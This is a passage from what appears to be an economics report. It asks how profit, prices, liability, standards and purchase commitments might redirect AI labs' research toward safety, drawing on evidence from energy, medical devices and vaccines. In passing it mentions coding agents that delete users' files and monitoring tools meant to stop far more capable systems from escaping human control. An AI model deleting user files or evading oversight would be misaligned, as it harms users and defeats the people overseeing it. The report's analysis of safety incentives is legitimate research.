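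Anthropic also told investors that the rules it advocates could slow its growth "relative to competitors". Mowshowitz read the prospectus as a refusal to slow down alone. On his reading, Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators by itself but would take other measures only if they applied to the whole industry. He also thought the prospectus played down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. About a month later, Anthropic delayed its next training run without waiting for other companies. Perhaps the prospectus understated the company's willingness to act alone. The delay may also have been a small sacrifice, as the AI Futures Project's estimate suggests, or easier to announce once the company had raised the money.

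Ordinary shareholders have little formal power to prevent such decisions. According to the Anthropic filing, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of the directors, and a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Two days before trading began, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, for at most about $64 billion. Despite the warnings and the founders' control, Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned, at a higher price, for a total of about $81 billion.

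Profit can still influence managers whom shareholders can't remove. A falling share price makes employees poorer, makes it harder to attract new hires with shares, and raises the cost of the next round of funding. Anthropic has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars, so it will depend on continued growth for years. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the people who can pause a release would keep that authority after the company missed a revenue target. Anthropic has been public for only a few weeks, so this has not yet been tested.

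### Why these events cannot isolate the effect of profit

As expected profits rose, so did several other factors that could change how labs divide their resources. Models became more capable, and therefore more dangerous, which gives a lab reason to spend more on safety whatever its profits. Public and political concern also grew. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed a statement warning that capabilities might soon advance faster than anyone could understand or control, according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and members of Congress wanted to act.

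A lab's accounts alone cannot show whether higher expected profits raised or lowered safety's share of its spending. Suppose the share rises from 5 to 6 percent while expected profits grow tenfold. If more dangerous models, new laws and worried staff would have raised the share to 10 percent had expected profits stayed the same, then higher expected profits lowered it by 4 percentage points. If those pressures would have had no effect by themselves, higher expected profits raised it by 1 point.

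The choice of events also introduces bias, so a tally of good and bad decisions would mostly reflect who chose to speak publicly. Labs publicise the models they hold back, while news of rushed tests and refused requests for chips usually comes from unhappy employees. Neither group reports the many weeks in which managers divide compute without a dispute. Anthropic dominates the record because it has disclosed the most, and it may be unusual among labs.

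Better evidence would start with regular figures for compute, staff time and spending at several labs, reported in the same categories and going back to before profits surged. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log details of every job, including its chip-hours, type of work and type of chip. They designed the logs to verify a slowdown, but researchers could also use them to track safety's share from week to week. Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough to detect a large cut in capabilities research, but the error could be too large to measure safety research if safety takes only about 6 percent of research compute.

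Researchers would need a change in expected profit that had nothing to do with capability or danger, like the one Medicare Part D provided for medicine. The federal government's order to stop using Anthropic's models reduced that company's expected sales without directly reducing its rivals'. If expected profit draws resources away from safety, the share of Anthropic's resources going to safety should have risen afterwards compared with other labs. But the dispute behind the order was about safeguards, so it may also have changed how Anthropic's staff and managers thought about safety. A tax change or copyright ruling that affected some labs much more than others would be a cleaner test.

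Another test would compare different kinds of safety work inside one lab. Customers will clearly pay for work that stops a coding agent from deleting their files, but almost none will pay for research on controlling systems far more capable than today's. Greater danger should lead the lab to invest more in both. If the research on future systems lost compute and staff to the work customers pay for as a major launch approached, and recovered afterwards, expected profit would be a likely cause.

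Labs also have records of the compute requests they refused. A dated list of requests from OpenAI's Superalignment team, and of the projects that received the chips instead, would show whether the team lost out to products, capabilities research or other safety work.

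## Prices, standards and liability that redirected research in other sectors

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes can profit from research that reduces the harm. Governments can create this incentive by putting a price on the harm, setting product standards, or letting victims sue. Expensive fuel has a similar effect without any policy, because drivers will pay more for a car that burns less.

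Suppose a research project would let a company cut its pollution by 10,000 tonnes a year. If the company pays a tax of $20 a tonne, the project is worth $200,000 a year. Under a standard, the project is worth what the company would lose by not complying, but cuts beyond the required level earn nothing. Under liability, the project is worth the compensation the company avoids, which depends on whether victims can prove who harmed them.

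### Energy and carbon prices

Energy prices rose sharply in the 1970s and fell back in the 1980s. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) used US patents from 1970 to 1994 to test whether inventors responded. Higher prices led to more energy-saving inventions, as did a better stock of existing knowledge.

Popp's model assumes that inventors judge future prices from past ones, giving each earlier year about 83 percent as much weight as the year after it. If energy prices rise by 10 percent and stay there, energy-saving technology's share of all patents grows by about 0.6 percent in the first year. Over time the effect adds up to:

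0.6% × (1 + 0.83 + 0.83² + …) = 0.6%/(1 − 0.83) ≈ 3.5%

About half of this comes within four years. The response is modest, since a share of 2 percent would eventually become 2.07 percent.

Ley, Stucki and Woerter found a response of similar size in 18 countries over 30 years. When energy prices had been 10 percent higher over the previous five years, industries produced 3.4 percent more green inventions. The ratio of green to other inventions rose by 4.8 percent, which implies that other inventions fell slightly.

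Popp used national totals, so a recession or boom that affected both energy prices and patents could distort the result. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues reduced this problem in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016) by comparing car-industry companies that faced different fuel prices. They followed 3,412 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005, counting only inventions patented in the United States, Europe and Japan. For each company, they averaged national fuel prices, giving more weight to large economies and to countries where the company had sought patents before 1986. A rise in German fuel taxes therefore counted for more at a company that expected to sell in Germany.

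When fuel cost 10 percent more, companies filed about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones the following year. The response was much the same after two or three years. The dirty group included work on making combustion engines more efficient, so Aghion and colleagues also split it in two:

| Technology | Change in patents when fuel costs 10 percent more |
|---|---|
| Electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars | About 8 percent more |
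| More efficient combustion engines | About 3 percent more, not statistically distinguishable from zero |
| Other combustion-engine technology | About 8 percent fewer |

Fuel-efficient engines resemble AI work that improves both capabilities and safety. Higher fuel prices make efficiency more valuable, but they also shrink the market for all cars that burn fuel.

Raising fuel taxes by 10 percent had a smaller effect because tax is only part of what drivers pay. Clean patents rose by about 4 percent and dirty ones fell by about 2 percent. The fall in dirty patents is less certain than the rise in clean ones. When Aghion and colleagues used their main method but started the analysis in 1991 instead of 1986, the rise in clean patents was still about 8 percent, but the fall in dirty ones shrank to about 2 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

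Companies that had done a lot of dirty research tended to keep doing it, as the theory of path dependence predicts. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, the stock of clean knowledge did not overtake the dirty stock until well after 2030 if fuel prices stayed at their 2005 level. A permanent 40 percent price rise brought this forward to 2020. Within a year or so, a price change can alter which new projects companies choose, but even a large increase may take 15 years to overcome an established lead.

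Part of the reason may be that researchers do not switch fields easily. In *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, Dugoua and Gerarden (2023) found that very few inventors patent in both clean and dirty energy. They estimated that clean patenting would rise by about a third if the price of natural gas rose by the cost of the damage its carbon emissions cause. If AI researchers can move between capabilities and safety more easily, a similar incentive could work faster in AI.

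The EU carbon market allowed a closer comparison between companies that had to pay for their emissions and companies that did not. Since 2005, operators of more than 12,000 power stations and industrial plants have needed a tradable permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The rules cover only large plants, such as glass factories that can melt more than 20 tonnes a day, so two similar companies can face different rules because one has a slightly larger factory.

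Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, matched 3,428 companies regulated under the carbon market with unregulated companies in the same country and industry that had similar sales, ages and patent records. They compared patents from 2005 to 2009 with those from the previous five years. The regulated companies filed 316 low-carbon patents in the later period, about 84 more than they would have filed without the carbon market, an increase of 36 percent (margin of error 20 to 69 percent). Their other patents rose by about 2 percent, so the extra low-carbon research doesn't seem to have displaced other work.

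The carbon market had little effect on total low-carbon patenting in Europe. If all 5,568 regulated companies in the data responded the same way, it raised their low-carbon patents by 9 percent and the European total by less than 1 percent. It accounts for about 2 percent of the growth in such patents after 2005. Calel and Dechezleprêtre also found no clear response among companies that had previously filed joint patents with regulated ones, even though such companies were possible suppliers of new technology to the regulated ones. The 36 percent figure is less certain than its margin of error suggests, because a comparison with similar American companies showed no increase.

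A low carbon price helps explain the small total. Permits cost about €10 a tonne on average, which would have raised industrial electricity prices by about 5 percent if power companies had passed on the full cost. By Popp's estimates, a price increase of that size would eventually raise energy-saving technology's share of patents by less than 2 percent. Power companies could also cut emissions by running gas-fired stations more and coal-fired stations less, which required no research.

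### Standards for appliances and power stations

A standard can remove the worst products from sale without prompting anyone to invent better ones. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, separated these two effects for air conditioners and gas water heaters sold in the United States between 1958 and 1993. They used Sears catalogues, among other sources, to track the price, size and energy use of the models on sale.

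Higher energy prices shifted innovation towards energy efficiency for some products but did not affect the overall pace of innovation. Rising prices accounted for a quarter to a half of the improvement in efficiency after 1973, and most of the response came within five years. Standards worked mainly by forcing inefficient models off the market. A sizeable part of the improvement would have happened without higher prices or standards.

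Companies responded more strongly to energy prices after the government required labels showing how much energy each appliance used. A label lets customers see which air conditioner will save them money, so the manufacturer can charge for the improved efficiency. Assurance could similarly let customers see which AI systems are safer, so developers could charge for safety where customers want it.

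The wording of a standard can also determine what companies invent. American rules from the 1970s effectively required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from chimney gases. A 1990 law replaced this approach with tradable permits for sulphur dioxide, and trading began in 1995. Popp (2003), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, used records from individual power stations to measure how new patents affected their scrubbers. Inventions under the old rules made scrubbers cheaper to run, but only those made after the 1990 law made them better at removing pollution.

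Suppose a power station produces 10,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year and has to remove 90 percent of it. The owner would gain nothing from a new scrubber that removed 95 percent. If the owner instead needs a $150 permit for each tonne that escapes, the same scrubber saves $75,000 a year. An AI rule requiring labs to run one particular test could likewise lead to cheaper ways of running the test without producing safer models.

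But permits did not lead to more research overall. According to studies that Calel and Dechezleprêtre review, patents on controlling sulphur dioxide fell steeply after 1995, and scrubbers improved only in the early years of trading. Power companies could meet the limit by switching to coal with less sulphur, which accounted for about half of the reduction in emissions, according to early estimates. Their customers paid less for clean air as a result, but inventors had a smaller market. This fits the finding by Acemoglu and colleagues that a price on pollution works best alongside research subsidies.

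### Whether strict rules pay for themselves

The business scholar Michael Porter argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules can make companies more competitive, because managers forced to rethink how they work may find savings that exceed the cost of complying. If this idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, applied to AI, a lab could follow strict safety rules without giving up any profit.

The evidence that rules can stimulate research is much stronger than the evidence that they pay for themselves. Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, found that American industries spent more on research after their compliance costs rose, but did not obtain more patents. Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, cited government figures showing that companies recovered only about 2 percent of their pollution control spending through savings.

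Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012) found in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* that stricter air-quality rules in some counties made polluting factories there about 2.6 percent less productive. Some companies find savings when they are regulated, but if large savings were common, many companies would have found them without a rule.

A rule that costs companies money can still be worthwhile if it spares other people more harm than it costs. Companies have good reason to oppose such a rule, so their opposition is weak evidence of whether it is a good one.

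### How scanner accidents shifted research towards safety

Computed tomography (CT) scanners combine X-rays from many angles into a detailed picture of the inside of the body. Their makers have long faced a choice between capability and safety, because a higher dose of radiation makes the picture clearer but may also raise the patient's risk of cancer. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, measured how research changed after a series of radiation overdoses became public.

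In October 2009, the FDA warned hospitals that Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had mistakenly given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT scans. The hospital had changed the scanner's settings, and the FDA later concluded that the manufacturers had not broken its rules. Over the next two years, The New York Times published more than 20 articles about the dangers of medical radiation. The share of patients who believed that CT scans could increase their lifetime risk of cancer was 3 percent in a 2002 survey and 25 percent in a 2010 survey.

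Galasso and Luo compared eight categories of patents on controlling radiation with 132 other categories for the same kinds of device. From 2010, each safety category gained about 3.4 patents a year, about 110 percent more than the 1.6 implied by the trend in the other categories. Across all eight categories, that is roughly 27 safety patents a year instead of 13, which would raise safety's share of patents in the field from about 3 percent to between 6 and 7 percent. Patenting in the other categories stayed fairly stable, so safety patenting rose without an obvious fall in other research.

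The comparison could still exaggerate the increase if companies had moved money to safety from other scanner research that would otherwise have grown. Galasso and Luo also compared safety patents with patents on other diagnostic devices and on medical implants, and found increases of 56 to 87 percent. When they excluded companies that patented in both scanner safety and implants, the increase fell to 36 percent, but this also removed more than half of the safety patents.

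The increase in safety patents did not become statistically significant until 2013, but the number of new products rose sooner. Companies applied to the FDA to sell about 30 percent more new radiation devices than they otherwise would have, and most of the increase came from products whose applications mentioned dose. Some of the earliest changes were simple, such as showing the dose on a screen or sounding an alert when it was too high.

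Companies also revived a much more ambitious technique, iterative reconstruction, which can reduce the dose by up to 90 percent. A computer starts with a rough image and improves it step by step. Engineers had known about the technique since the 1970s but had shelved it because it took 45 minutes to produce an image of one slice of the body, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method. Even on modern computers it was slower, and radiologists needed about 90 days to adjust to its unfamiliar images. One industry insider told Galasso and Luo that before the accidents, doctors mainly wanted to "see more stuff".

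Fear of radiation reduced the use of scanners but increased demand for safer ones. Among Medicare patients, high-radiation scans fell by about 20 percent relative to other imaging. Yet hospitals became about 25 percent more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. Hospitals also advertised their low-dose scanners to patients.

Regulation does not fully explain these results, because the FDA and the industry's new standards called only for the simpler features, not for iterative reconstruction. Liability law did not change, but hospitals already faced lawsuits over mistakes, which probably made them more willing to pay for safer machines.

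Large firms gained the most from the new demand. According to the published version of *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, large and small firms increased their patenting by similar amounts, but large firms introduced more new products and did more with iterative reconstruction. They had the money to develop it and the sales staff to persuade hospitals to accept its drawbacks.

Accidents do not always have this effect. Galasso and Luo describe one study in which medical device recalls reduced innovation at the company responsible but increased it at rivals. In another, a drug's withdrawal had the opposite effects. The scanner makers had an unusual advantage. Because hospital staff had caused the overdoses, customers could lose confidence in old scanners without losing confidence in their makers.

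### When liability drives suppliers away

Liability can also lead companies to stop selling a useful product. Around 1990, patients whose implants had failed sued companies that had supplied only the plastic, partly because some implant makers were too small to pay. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2018), Galasso and Luo compared implants with other medical devices before and after these lawsuits. Suppliers restricted sales of plastic to implant makers, and implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to patents on other devices. The suppliers did not noticeably change their own plastics research.

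Suppose a chemical company earns $100,000 a year by selling plastic for implants and has a 1 percent chance each year of losing $50 million in a lawsuit. Its expected loss is $500,000 a year, so it would rather give up the sales. Research could make the plastic safer, but sales this small would not pay for much research. The company can sell its plastic to other customers, while an implant maker may have no substitute for it.

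Other evidence suggests that moderate liability encourages innovation. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo studied American states that limited doctors' liability for malpractice. Companies then patented fewer medical devices, especially in fields where patients sue most often. Doctors may buy new devices partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, which would explain the decline. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Moore found that liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15 percent at the average manufacturer in their data, but that very high liability costs reduced innovation.

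Even when liability increases safety research, it may favour the wrong kind. Galasso and Luo (2023) point out in *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation* that safety features differ in how much customers will pay for them and in how well they protect a company in court. For example, a warning that nurses routinely ignore might help a manufacturer defend itself but prevent few injuries.

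### Conditions for success

These policies worked best when people could measure the harm. A scanner can display its radiation dose, and a power company can measure the sulphur leaving a chimney, so buyers and regulators could reward a small improvement long before it prevented an identifiable death. Developers can likewise count how often a coding agent deletes the wrong file, but they have no such count for catastrophes that have not happened, and a test score is a useful substitute only if it predicts real danger.

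To redirect research, these measures also had to fall on a company that could pay and could not leave the market cheaply. An electricity company cannot easily abandon a power station, so it has a reason to look for cleaner ways to run it. The chemical companies could pay, but they earned so little from implants that leaving was the cheapest way to avoid lawsuits. A lab that earns most of its revenue from AI is more like the electricity company, although it could still withdraw a small product or a free model whose legal risk exceeded its value.

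Companies also needed a plausible technical solution. In Galasso and Luo's model of the choice between quality and safety, greater fear of a product always shifts research towards safer versions, but it increases total research only if existing products are far less safe than science allows. Otherwise, companies may cut more research on risky products than they add on safe ones. Scanner makers could turn to an existing method, iterative reconstruction. AI companies know many ways to reduce everyday errors but have no established method for controlling systems far more capable than today's, so higher penalties might make them more cautious about such systems without producing a way to control them.

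Finally, companies had to expect the incentive to last. In the raw European data, regulated companies did not pull ahead of others in low-carbon patents until 2008, when the carbon market entered a second phase that people expected to be stricter. During the first phase, the permit price fell almost to zero, and companies could not carry spare permits over to the second. The price of permits for future delivery stayed above the current price, which suggests that companies were already planning for tighter limits.

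Doubt about whether a rule will last can stop research even while companies obey the rule. Suppose a safety project costs $7 million, takes four years and would then save a company $2 million a year in penalties for five years. If the company were certain the rule would survive, it would expect to gain $3 million. If it sees a 40 percent chance that the government will repeal the rule before the project is finished, the expected savings fall from $10 million to $6 million, which is less than the project costs, so the company will not start it.

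## Policies that created demand or paid for research in other sectors

Governments can also support research that companies would otherwise neglect. They can reward results by promising to buy a product, granting exclusive rights to sell it or offering a prize, which economists call "pull" funding. Or they can pay for effort through grants and tax credits, which is called "push" funding.

Suppose a research project costs $100 million and has a one in five chance of producing a vaccine. A government could give a company a $100 million grant, or promise to pay it $500 million for a working vaccine. Either way, the government's expected cost is $100 million. But if the company privately knows that the chance is only one in 50, the promise is worth only $10 million to it. It will still accept the grant, but it won't start the project in return for the promise. A government that pays for results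 therefore doesn't have to judge which projects are promising, but it must describe the result it wants.

| Form of payment | What the payer has to know in advance | What the payer loses if the research fails |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed purchase | What to buy, how to test it, and what price will attract companies | Nothing |
| Prize | What counts as success, how to test it, and how large a prize to offer | Nothing |
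| Exclusive rights | Which products qualify, and how long the rights should last | Nothing |
| Grant | Which researchers and projects are promising | The whole grant |
| Tax credit | Which spending qualifies | A share of the company's costs |

### Three policies that made vaccines more profitable

*Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) studied three American policies that raised the expected return on vaccines against six diseases or groups of diseases. In 1986, Congress created a fund that protected makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine. In 1993, Medicare began to pay for flu vaccination. Officials intended the policies to get existing vaccines to more people, not to encourage new ones. Finkelstein found no sign that a scientific advance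 had prompted the policies or that companies had anticipated them.

She compared these vaccines with vaccines against 26 diseases that the policies did not affect, such as malaria and chickenpox. Vaccines share much of their technology, so a scientific advance should help both groups. She repeated the comparison with smaller sets of diseases that had early trials, an existing vaccine or good technical prospects.

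| Vaccine | Policy | New clinical trials a year, 1983–1986 | New clinical trials a year, 1996–1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B | Recommendation for all infants | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| Flu | Medicare coverage | 0 | 3 |
| Whooping cough | Protection from lawsuits | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | Protection from lawsuits | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Polio | Protection from lawsuits | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | Protection from lawsuits | 0.25 | 0.25 |
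| Average of the 26 other diseases | None | 0.09 | 0.6 |

After allowing for the general growth in vaccine research, Finkelstein estimated that the policies added 1.2 to 1.3 trials a year for each affected disease. Before the policies, each had about 0.5 trials a year. The increase began about a year after each policy and lasted until the data ended. Approvals of new vaccines also rose after seven years. Trials for other diseases did not slow down, so companies don't seem to have taken the money from other vaccines.

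For each extra dollar of expected annual revenue, companies spent only about 6 cents more a year on developing vaccines. Finkelstein suggested that the increase was small because companies had a limited number of products they could test easily and cheaply.

The flu policy shows that expected revenue can influence research even if the revenue never arrives. Industry forecasters thought that Medicare coverage would lead almost all older people to get vaccinated, but it raised the vaccination rate by at most 15 percentage points, and possibly not at all. Companies started the trials anyway, because they had planned them around the forecast.

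Finkelstein found no significant increase in early research, measured by patents and preclinical trials (which test vaccines in animals), even allowing for a delay of up to ten years. The data are too poor, however, to conclude that early research never responds to such policies. She estimated an increase of about 0.1 preclinical trials a year for each disease, but the margin of error extends to more than 0.4, which would nearly double the average.

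In the first three years, almost all of the extra trials came from companies that already sold vaccines. People in the industry confirmed that companies often shelve a vaccine after animal tests if it looks unprofitable, so a larger market probably led them to resume work on vaccines they had shelved. Medicare Part D similarly increased drug development, with no clear rise in basic science.

The extra research was useful only where existing vaccines left room for improvement. The hepatitis B vaccine was already about 95 percent effective, and the policy brought vaccination close to its practical maximum. Companies that developed rival versions mostly competed for the same customers. Finkelstein counted their spending of about $20 million a year as waste, though this was far less than the $7 billion a year in benefits from wider vaccination.

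The existing flu vaccine was only 58 percent effective. Finkelstein estimated that better flu vaccines could bring benefits of $4.3 billion to $9.5 billion a year, more than Medicare coverage achieved by increasing use of the existing one. But for the lower figure, she assumed that all vaccinated older people would receive a nasal vaccine approved in 2003. The FDA has licensed that vaccine only for people aged 2 to 49, so it did not deliver the benefit she attributed to the policy.

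### How less liability encouraged a protective product

The 1986 vaccine injury fund complicates the case for making companies pay for harm. Lawsuits over side effects had driven many manufacturers out of the market for childhood vaccines. Under the new system, the government taxed each dose and used the money to compensate injured people without requiring them to prove fault, though it usually paid less than a court would have awarded. Trials of vaccines against whooping cough, diphtheria and tetanus then increased, while the number of polio and measles vaccine trials changed little.

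Suppose a vaccine prevents $100 million of illness a year, causes $5 million of injuries and earns its maker $4 million before any lawsuits. If the maker has to pay for the injuries, it loses $1 million a year and stops production, even though the vaccine does far more good than harm. The maker pays for all the injuries but can't collect most of the value of the vaccine's benefits, some of which go to people who never bought it.

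This argument supports lower liability for products that mainly protect people. A tool that detects dangerous behaviour in AI systems might qualify, since its maker could face a lawsuit whenever the tool missed something. The argument is much weaker for a general-purpose AI model. Protecting its developer from lawsuits would make capabilities research more profitable too, and remove one reason to make the model safe.

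### A promise to buy vaccines

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product at a set price if someone develops it. Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed such commitments in 2004 to encourage research on diseases such as malaria, whose victims mostly live in countries that can't pay high prices.

The commitment addresses what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a vaccine costs $500 million to develop and $1 a dose to make, and a company hopes to sell 200 million doses at $4 each. That would leave $600 million after production costs, enough to cover the research. But once the vaccine exists, an aid agency could offer just $2 a dose. The company would accept, since it would still make $200 million after production costs, but it would lose $300 million once research is included. A company that foresees this will not start unless somebody guarantees the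 price beforehand.

In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), Kremer, Levin and Snyder review the first trial of such a commitment, which they had helped to design. In 2007, the Gates Foundation and five countries pledged $1.5 billion for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Gavi, an organisation that buys vaccines for poorer countries, ran the scheme from 2009.

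Manufacturers competed for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. Each manufacturer's share of the fund depended on how much of the expected annual need of 200 million doses it promised to supply. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, so each could receive 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million, as a subsidy on its early sales. Both later expanded their supply.

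Linking the subsidy to promised supply gave companies a reason to build larger factories. Suppose instead that a fund of $100 million pays $2 for each dose sold, with no supply commitment. A company with no rivals can collect all of it in one year by making 50 million doses, or in about five years by making 10 million a year. If the unspent money earns interest for the company, waiting costs it nothing. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2020), by the same three economists, uses a formal model to show that such a fund would not make the company build extra capacity.

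By 2016, manufacturers were supplying more than 160 million doses of pneumococcal vaccine a year. Vaccination in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than it did for the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought without a commitment. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly, 67 million fewer infants would have received it, according to Kremer and colleagues. But the two vaccines differed in other ways. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* credits the results to other programmes and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization (WHO) as well as the commitment.

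It is much more doubtful whether the promise led to any new research. Gavi's chief executive, Seth Berkley, said it had helped bring about GSK's and Pfizer's vaccines, which covered more of the strains found in poor countries. Manica Balasegaram of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, replied in Development Today that this was "simply not true". MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and that other manufacturers had begun their research before the scheme existed. Pfizer and GSK received 82 percent of the money.

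Gavi's final evaluation found no evidence that the commitment had accelerated research on new vaccines, which supports MSF's main point, although the commitment did encourage vials that hold several doses and are cheaper to supply. Kremer and colleagues also accept that the improved vaccines were already in late-stage trials when donors made the commitment. A third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019. The prospect of the remaining money may have encouraged its development, but the project also received substantial push funding, so its success can't be credited to the commitment alone.

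MSF also argued that donors paid too much. Kremer and colleagues replied that a buyer should offer more than it expects a vaccine to cost, because children go unprotected if the manufacturer refuses. By their calculation, paying $3.50 a dose was better than paying $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 percent risk of refusal. They conceded that at least one of the two manufacturers would probably have accepted less, since both kept supplying the vaccine after the price fell to $2.90.

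The scheme is therefore better evidence that a guaranteed market increases production than that it leads to inventions. Donors chose a product that was nearly finished, so the scheme does not show that the original proposal would fail. Kremer and colleagues suggest that such choices have a political explanation, because companies with nearly finished products have the most to gain from lobbying and politicians want results before they leave office.

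### Vouchers for faster reviews

In 2007, Congress created a cheaper reward, the priority review voucher. A company that wins approval for a treatment for certain neglected tropical diseases can receive a voucher for faster FDA review of another drug, with a target of six months instead of ten. The company can use the voucher or sell it. For a drug with expected sales of $900 million a year, four extra months on the market could bring in $300 million. Congress later extended the vouchers to treatments for rare childhood diseases and some medical emergencies.

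The evidence that vouchers lead to new treatments is weak. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported in 2020 that the few existing studies had found little or no effect on drug development, but all seven companies it interviewed said that vouchers had been a factor in their decisions. During a lapse in the childhood disease programme, Michele Oshman of the Biotechnology Innovation Organization said in Bio.News' *Orphan Drug Congress* (2025) that the lapse and Medicare price negotiation were together having a "tremendous chilling effect" on rare disease research. Her organisation represents companies that benefit from the vouchers, and she did not separate the effects of the two causes.

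Vouchers also target rewards poorly. A voucher's price depends on how much another company wants to speed up an unrelated drug, so a modest improvement can earn as much as a cure. The price falls as the government issues more vouchers.

### Paying for trials of drugs for rare diseases

The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 encouraged companies to develop drugs for rare diseases, mainly by subsidizing their research. Companies had neglected these diseases, and the FDA had approved only 36 drugs for them by 1982. The Act gave companies a tax credit worth half the cost of clinical trials. It also gave them seven years of exclusive rights to sell each drug for the rare disease it treated, but most of the drugs already had patents, so the credit was the more important incentive.

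*Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization* (Yin, 2006) compared 1,023 rare diseases with 148 uncommon diseases that affected too many people to qualify under the Act. Between 1984 and 1994, the Act led to about 68 percent more new trials a year for the rare diseases. The effect was largest in the first three years, at 182 percent, and then shrank by more than half. As in Finkelstein's study of vaccines, companies seem to have begun by testing drugs they had shelved.

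For the rarest diseases, the increase was mostly temporary. Yin's published version, *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (2008), reports a sustained rise in trials only for the more common of the rare diseases. The difference between these groups was statistically uncertain in the earlier version, but it makes economic sense because a tax credit lowers a company's costs without giving it more customers.

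Suppose a trial costs $100 million and the credit pays half. A drug that would earn $40 million is still unprofitable, but one that would earn $70 million becomes worth testing. Even without the credit, the company would have tested a drug that would earn $150 million, so the government pays $50 million towards that trial without getting any additional research.

Some companies also changed how they described their work to qualify under the law, which covers diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. A company with a drug for 250,000 patients could seek approval for a subgroup of 150,000, claim the tax credit, and then sell the drug to the other patients too. Yin found that companies often divided diseases just above the limit but seldom divided those that already qualified. Doctors also prescribed drugs approved for such subgroups far more often than the subgroups' size would suggest.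 He estimated that about a quarter of the trials generated by the Act resulted from this splitting. At least 10 percent of the apparent effect came from relabelled trials that companies would have run anyway.

Congress halved the credit in 2017. According to BioCentury's *Not so bad*, drug developers and policy experts expected little effect on investment, because companies had stronger incentives, including the high prices they could charge for such drugs. Families USA (2025), a health care advocacy group, puts gross profit margins in the rare disease industry at more than 80 percent. If so, some of the credit now subsidises research that would be profitable without it.

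### Why a credit for all research leaves its direction unchanged

According to Yin, earlier American studies consistently found that companies spend more on research when a tax credit makes it cheaper. But a credit that covers every field equally gives companies no reason to favour one field over another.

In the earlier illustration with two fields, a lab spent $400 million on capabilities and $25 million on safety. If the government pays 20 percent of all research costs, the lab increases both by about 56 percent, to $625 million and $39 million, so safety's share stays at 5.9 percent. The lab does more safety research, but most of the additional money goes to capabilities. If the extra spending mainly raises researchers' wages, as Goolsbee found for government funding, safety groups outside the lab may end up with fewer staff.

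A 50 percent credit for safety alone would instead raise safety spending to $100 million and its share to 20 percent. But the lab could also report $100 million by relabelling $75 million of capabilities work as safety, and so collect a larger credit without doing any new research. Work that improves both capabilities and safety would be especially easy to relabel, so a targeted credit needs a definition of safety work that auditors can apply.

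A credit offered equally to safety and capabilities research could still change the direction of research if spending in one field responded more strongly to costs, or if the rules excluded some kinds of work. For example, a credit that covered training new models but not routine testing would favour capabilities.

### What a buyer has to specify and test

Before anyone can promise to buy a product, they have to define what would count as success. The pneumococcal scheme used a target product profile, a list of minimum technical requirements that a vaccine had to meet. Donors did not have to invent a way to test vaccines, because the scheme could use WHO's much older prequalification programme, which assesses the quality of vaccines before international agencies buy them. PATH's *Vaccine market-shaping 1980-2010* dates that programme to the 1980s.

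A simple requirement can be more effective than a sensible but vague one. The Orphan Drug Act at first covered only drugs that companies could prove would be unprofitable, which was difficult and costly. Companies hardly responded until a 1984 amendment introduced a limit of 200,000 patients. That limit then encouraged them to split diseases into smaller groups of patients to qualify. A rule therefore has to be clear enough for companies to rely on and hard to satisfy without doing the work the government wants.

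Kremer and colleagues warn that when a product hasn't been invented yet, a company may meet every written requirement and still make something people don't want. They propose making each country pay a small part of the price, a payment they call a "kill switch". If a vaccine passes its trials but is too hard to store in rural clinics, governments won't buy it and donors won't owe the subsidy.

The kill switch works only if buyers can tell whether the product is useful. A business can notice that a tool for monitoring coding agents raises constant false alarms and stop paying for it, but it can't tell from ordinary use whether the tool would stop a far more capable system from escaping human control, because the tool may never face such a system.

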